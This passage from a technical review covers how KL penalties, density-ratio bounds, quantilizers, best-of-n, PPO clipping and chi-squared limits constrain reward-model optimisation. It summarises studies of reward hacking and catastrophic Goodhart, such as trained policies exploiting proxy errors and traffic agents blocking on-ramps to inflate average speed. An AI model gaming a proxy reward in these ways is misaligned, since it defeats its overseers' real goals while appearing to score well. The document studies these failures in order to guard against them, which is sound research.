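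With a KL penalty, an occasional absurdly high score from the reward model can therefore change the policy a lot. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the ratio cannot exceed $e^{1/\lambda}$, but this limit is about 22,000 at $\lambda=0.1$. Converting scores to percentiles, as Khalaf and colleagues do in their theory, reduces the optimal policy's largest ratio to about 10 at the same $\lambda$. These figures are for the optimal policy, which training may not find, whereas best-of-n obeys its bound by construction.

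Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that the two methods produce exactly the same distribution when the proportion of base replies scoring below a given level rises exponentially up to the maximum score. They also prove that the methods converge as replies get longer, if each word depends only on a limited stretch of earlier text and the score is a sum of local scores. This convergence is in KL divergence per token, so the total divergence over a long reply need not shrink. The number of draws must also grow exponentially with length. At a limit of 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token reply requires about 22,000 draws.

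### What a limit on the average leaves open

A ratio bound of $B$ implies a KL divergence of at most $\log B$, because the KL divergence is the policy's average log ratio, and an average cannot exceed the maximum. But a KL divergence of at most $\log B$ does not imply a ratio bound of $B$. The kitchen robot with $\gamma=(0.90,0.099,0.001)$ and $p=(0.5,0.3,0.2)$ has a KL divergence of about 1.6 bits, and a policy with a ratio bound of 3 could have the same divergence. Yet the robot adds wild mushrooms 200 times as often as human cooks do, a log ratio of 7.6 bits. The average is much lower because the robot adds mushrooms only 20% of the time and the usual recipe contributes a negative term.

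The gap grows for rarer events. Raising an event's probability from a tiny $g$ to $s$ requires a KL divergence of roughly $s\log(1/g)$, so making the event a thousand times rarer only adds a constant to the logarithm. With a KL limit of $\log 10$, a policy can raise a one-in-a-million event to a probability of about 20 per cent. A ratio bound of 10 would cap its probability at one in 100,000.

Best-of-n also has a low KL divergence, at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$. For $n=10$ this is 1.40 nats, less than the 1.70 nats of the quantilizer with the same average percentile. Best-of-n therefore looks more cautious when measured by KL divergence, although its largest density ratio is nearly twice as high. Which is safer depends on whether the operators fear many moderate errors or a few concentrated among the highest-scoring outputs.

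### Clipping in PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm for RLHF, also contains a limit on a probability ratio, but the ratio compares the model with its own recent past. PPO collects a batch of replies from the current model, then adjusts the model on that batch. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the adjusted model divided by its probability when PPO collected the batch, and let $A$ estimate how much better than average the token turned out. PPO maximises the average of

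$$\min\big\{\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big\},$$

where clip replaces any $\rho$ outside the range with the nearest end of it. A typical $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Once a good token is 1.2 times as likely as before, making it still more likely brings no further gain on that batch.

PPO then collects a new batch, and the adjusted model becomes the new reference. After 100 batches, the permitted factors multiply to $1.2^{100}$, or about 80 million, for a single token. Clipping also doesn't strictly cap the ratio within one batch, because all tokens share the model's weights and an adjustment for one token can push another past the limit.

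Limits of this kind keep the estimates of $A$ reliable, which is a different purpose from Taylor's. The estimates come from the model that produced the batch, and they become unreliable once the adjusted model behaves very differently. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) draws the same distinction between these limits and the KL penalty, which is meant to contain errors in the reward itself. A developer who removed the KL penalty and kept the clipping would have no limit on the total departure from the base model.

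### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues ask whether a KL limit can contain a bad reward model, and prove that it cannot if the scores have a heavy tail. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,\Pr(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every }t>0.$$

If the base model's scores have a heavy tail and a finite mean, then for any target $M$ and any $\varepsilon>0$, some policy has an expected score above $M$ and a KL divergence from the base model below $\varepsilon$.

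One such policy raises the total probability of scores above a high threshold $t$ to $c/t$, for some constant $c$, and keeps the relative probabilities on each side of $t$ unchanged. The replies above the threshold each score more than $t$, so together they contribute at least $c$ to the expected score. The KL divergence is at most about $\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{\Pr(X>t)}$. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence tends to zero as $t$ grows.

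Suppose a base reply scores above $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for $x\ge1$, so the average score is 1.5. Setting $c=10$ produces these policies.

| Threshold t | Probability of a score above t | Expected score | KL divergence in nats | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 16 | 1.06 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 16 | 0.15 | 10 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 17 | 0.0003 | 10 trillion |

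The last policy has a KL divergence from the base model close to zero, yet its expected score is eleven times the base model's, and a larger $c$ would raise that score further. A ratio bound excludes all three policies unless the bound is very large. With $B=10$, no policy can have an expected score above 3.2, the average score of the top tenth of the base model's outputs.

The theorem applies to language models because a model builds its reply one token at a time, with no outside randomness, and the reward depends only on the finished text. If the true reward has a light tail and errors give the proxy a heavy one, a policy's proxy score can go to infinity as its KL divergence from the base model goes to zero, while its true reward ends up no higher than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. With a light tail, the probability of extreme values falls at least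 exponentially fast, so a small KL divergence permits only a small change in the average true reward.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. With a fixed penalty $\lambda$, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and KL divergence both grow without limit, in which case the true reward could grow too. They are more worried about a fixed KL cap. A policy that already scores very highly by exploiting errors can score still higher by making the exploits more extreme and giving up some ordinary quality to stay within the cap.

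The tail also matters to a quantilizer. Conditioning on a score of at least $t$ gives the same distribution as sampling from the top fraction of $\gamma$, so another of their theorems describes what happens as $q$ shrinks to zero. Let the score be $V+X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ an independent error. The theorem requires that:

- $V$ has a finite mean;
- $X$ is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail;
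- the tail of $V$ is lighter than that of $X$ by more than a factor of $t$.

The average true reward of the top fraction then returns to that of $\gamma$, because nearly all the highest scores come from large errors. If the error's tail is light enough and $V$ has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit as $q$ shrinks. So the ratio bound protects a quantilizer against heavy-tailed errors at any fixed $q$, but it can't make a score with such errors useful for selection.

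Independence between the error and the true reward is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues describe an error that averages zero at every level of true reward but occurs only where the true reward is between −1 and 1. Its tail is light, but heavier than that of the true reward. Nearly all of the highest scores then come from that range, so extreme selection for high scores brings the true reward to at most 1.

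Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. Pythia's scores for 30,000 random token sequences were roughly normal, as were Starling's for 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Starling's scores for random sequences were harder to classify. Because sampling seldom reaches the extremes, they also searched for sequences that Starling would score highly. Using the best sequence they found 1 per cent of the time would give a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They could not search every sequence, so a much better exploit may exist.

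These tests suggest that heavy tails are not the main problem with these two models. Yet in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), which Kwa and colleagues discuss, true performance fell as training increased the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to errors that depend on the true reward. They also expect some future rewards to have heavy tails, since many real quantities do. Bounding the reward removes the heavy tail, but a stock trader with a capped reward has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

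### Chi-squared limits

The chi-squared divergence uses the average of the density ratio itself, where KL divergence averages its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(p\,\|\,\gamma)=\sum_a p(a)\,\frac{p(a)}{\gamma(a)}-1.$$

It lies between the other two limits, since

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\gamma)\;\le\;\log\big(1+\chi^2(p\,\|\,\gamma)\big)\;\le\;\log B.$$

For the kitchen robot, the average ratio is about 41, or 5.4 bits, compared with 1.6 bits for KL divergence and 7.6 bits for the largest ratio. The next table shows how likely a rare event can become under each limit. Each limit is set to its value for a policy that makes a tenth of $\gamma$ ten times as likely and drops the rest.

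| Probability under γ | Ratio at most 10 | Chi-squared at most 9 | KL at most log 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.001% | 0.3% | 20% |
| One in a billion | 0.000001% | 0.009% | 13% |
| One in a trillion | 0.000000001% | 0.0003% | 9% |

Under a chi-squared limit, the largest probability a policy can give a rare event scales with the square root of the event's probability under the trusted distribution. For very rare disasters, this limit is much weaker than a density-ratio bound and much stronger than a KL limit.

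More generally, replacing $\gamma$ with $p$ changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under $\gamma$ times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. To use this bound, operators need to know the hidden cost's standard deviation under $\gamma$ as well as its average. A cost of a million with probability one in a million averages 1 but has a standard deviation of about 1,000.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a guarantee on this fact. They call a proxy $\rho$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $\rho>0$ across the situations and actions that occur under a base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Let $G$ be the policy's gain in true reward over the base policy and $\tilde G$ its gain in proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Then,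 for any policy that never does what the base policy never does,

$$G\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\Big(\tilde G-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The reason is that the proxy, measured in its own standard deviations, equals $\rho$ times the true reward plus a remainder with standard deviation $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. Optimising the proxy can raise the remainder's average by at most that standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward.

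The formula also applies to a quantilizer making a single decision, whose chi-squared divergence is $1/q-1$. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the scores are normally distributed. With $q=0.2$, the average score rises by 1.40 standard deviations, and the guaranteed gain in true reward is 0.25. With $q=0.1$, the score rises by 1.76, but the guarantee drops to −0.06. A correlation of 0.8 is high for a learned reward, so guaranteed improvement requires gentle selection. The actual gain may be much larger, because the formula assumes the worst possible remainder.

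Laidlaw and colleagues also change which distribution the penalty applies to. The usual KL penalty compares the two policies' choices in each situation, while theirs compares how often each policy reaches a situation and takes each action there, much as Kosoy's linear program limits time spent in each state. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy in its individual choices but drove glucose levels far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, the two comparisons are equivalent.

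They tested the penalties in five environments with known true rewards. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true aim was short journey times. Cars trained only on the proxy blocked the on-ramps, which sped up traffic already on the motorway but left the other cars waiting. For the chatbot, the true reward came from a large reward model and the proxy from a smaller one. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, at the best penalty strength for each method.

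| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, individual choices | Chi-squared, situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than its base policy. Much of the improvement in the last column comes from comparing situations rather than from replacing KL with chi-squared. In the glucose task, a KL penalty on situations and actions reached −48.9, whereas a chi-squared penalty on individual choices reached only −74.8. In the chatbot task, chi-squared did better by 0.13, which is less than the variation between KL runs. Picking the best penalty strength required measuring the true reward, which operators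 often can't do. However, the chi-squared penalties worked well over a wider range of strengths.

### Coverage

The average density ratio $1+\chi^2$ also measures coverage, which is how well draws from the base model represent what another policy would do. If the reward model's error has a root-mean-square size of $\varepsilon$ on base replies, its average size on the policy's replies is at most

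$$\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2(p\,\|\,\gamma)}.$$

For best-of-n, $1+\chi^2$ is $n^2/(2n-1)$, or about $n/2$. With best-of-100, the reward model's errors can therefore be about seven times as large, on average, as in its tests on ordinary replies.

Like a quantilizer, best-of-n needs a large ratio bound to reliably find good replies that the base model rarely produces. Developers can raise $n$ to find these replies, but the reward model's errors can then have a larger effect on which reply is chosen.

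More draws can therefore make the result worse. Khalaf and colleagues cite *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) for a proof that best-of-n suffers from reward hacking when $n$ is large.

### Where true reward starts to fall

Khalaf and colleagues prove that if the true reward is bounded, its expected value under best-of-n changes direction at most once as $n$ grows. In reward hacking, it rises to a peak, the hacking threshold, and then falls. This pattern occurs when true reward increases with the score among the lowest-scoring replies but decreases with it among the highest-scoring.

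In the toy example, the true reward at percentile $u$ is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, scaled so that its maximum, near the 92nd percentile, is 1. A simple formula gives its average under best-of-n.

| n | Ratio bound | KL divergence in nats | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 12 | 1.57 | 0.68 |
| 13 | 13 | 1.64 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.62 | 0.27 |

Best-of-n peaks at 12 or 13 draws. A quantilizer does better on this example because its cut-off excludes the mediocre replies that best-of-n sometimes returns. It reaches 0.80 with $q=0.14$ and a largest ratio of about 7. But it too fails if $q$ is too small, since the true reward is zero at the very top.

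Khalaf and colleagues then created reward hacking deliberately. They had a language model write 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and used a reward model's scores as the true reward. For the proxy, they reversed the ranking within the highest-scoring summaries and left the rest unchanged. Even when they reversed only the top 5 per cent, a well-tuned soft best-of-n earned about 10 per cent more true reward than best-of-n with about 50 or more draws.

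A more realistic test used small reward models as proxies, trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. Scores from an established reward model served as the true reward, with 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the true reward rose and then fell as $n$ grew. In others the proxy was misleading from the start, and the best choice was a single draw from the base model. Therefore, no single value of $n$ is safe for every reward model.

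Their remedy, HedgeTune, finds the peak from a sample of replies that have both proxy and true scores. It tunes $n$ for best-of-n or the temperature for soft best-of-n, and the tuned settings avoided the decline. The true scores can come from a judge too expensive to use on every reply. Conformal policy control has a similar calibration step, but HedgeTune's is designed to maximize average true reward, not to limit a failure rate. A rare harm missing from the sample would not affect the chosen setting, though the density ratio would still be at most $n$.

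### Which remedies help

Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest score that any policy can reach for a given KL divergence, and compared three methods against this limit on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and giving safe answers. Best-of-n came close to the limit for every $n$ from 1 to 10,000. PPO and a related training method, GRPO, fell well short of it even after an extensive search for good settings. Best-of-n also bounds the density ratio, but it requires $n$ draws for every answer.

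These experiments measured gains with the same reward model that guided the choice of replies, so they do not identify a KL divergence at which true reward fell. In theory, true reward can fall because the optimal policy amplifies errors in the scores. An error of $\delta$ in a reply's score multiplies the reply's weight in that policy by $e^{\delta/\lambda}$. An error of 1 therefore multiplies the weight by about 2.7 when $\lambda=1$ and by about 22,000 when $\lambda=0.1$.

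One possible remedy is to average several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the expected loss of true reward from using the average of $m$ models instead of the true reward shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$. The proof requires bounded rewards and independent models whose errors average to zero for every reply. That last condition is doubtful when all the models learn from the same people, because a shared bias toward long or flattering replies would remain in the average. Their experiments did not test ensembles.

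Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, fix the target policy so that extra computation no longer loosens the limit. Their method, QAlign, samples from the optimal policy for a chosen KL penalty. It starts with one reply, cuts it at a random point and lets the base model rewrite the rest. It then accepts the new version with probability

$$\min\Big\{1,\;e^{(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})/\lambda}\,\frac{\text{old length}}{\text{new length}}\Big\}$$

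and repeats. After many steps, the accepted replies approximate draws from the optimal policy. QAlign returns the most common answer among them or, for open-ended questions, the reply most similar to the others.

On mathematics tests with a specialised reward model, best-of-n became less accurate with more draws, but QAlign did not. With a general reward model, QAlign raised average accuracy over a set of tests by 57 per cent relative to a single reply. It also beat plain and weighted majority voting, so the final vote does not explain the whole gain. But these tests measure accuracy, and a KL penalty still does not cap how much it can raise the probability of a very rare reply with an extremely high score.

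Choosing at random from the best $k$ of $M$ draws would also allow computation to increase without changing the limit. Doubling both $k$ and $M$ brings the system closer to a true quantilizer and leaves the ratio bound at $M/k$. Laidlaw and colleagues list quantilizers among the alternatives to their method, but neither they nor Khalaf, Monteiro Paes or Faria and their co-authors report testing one on a language model.
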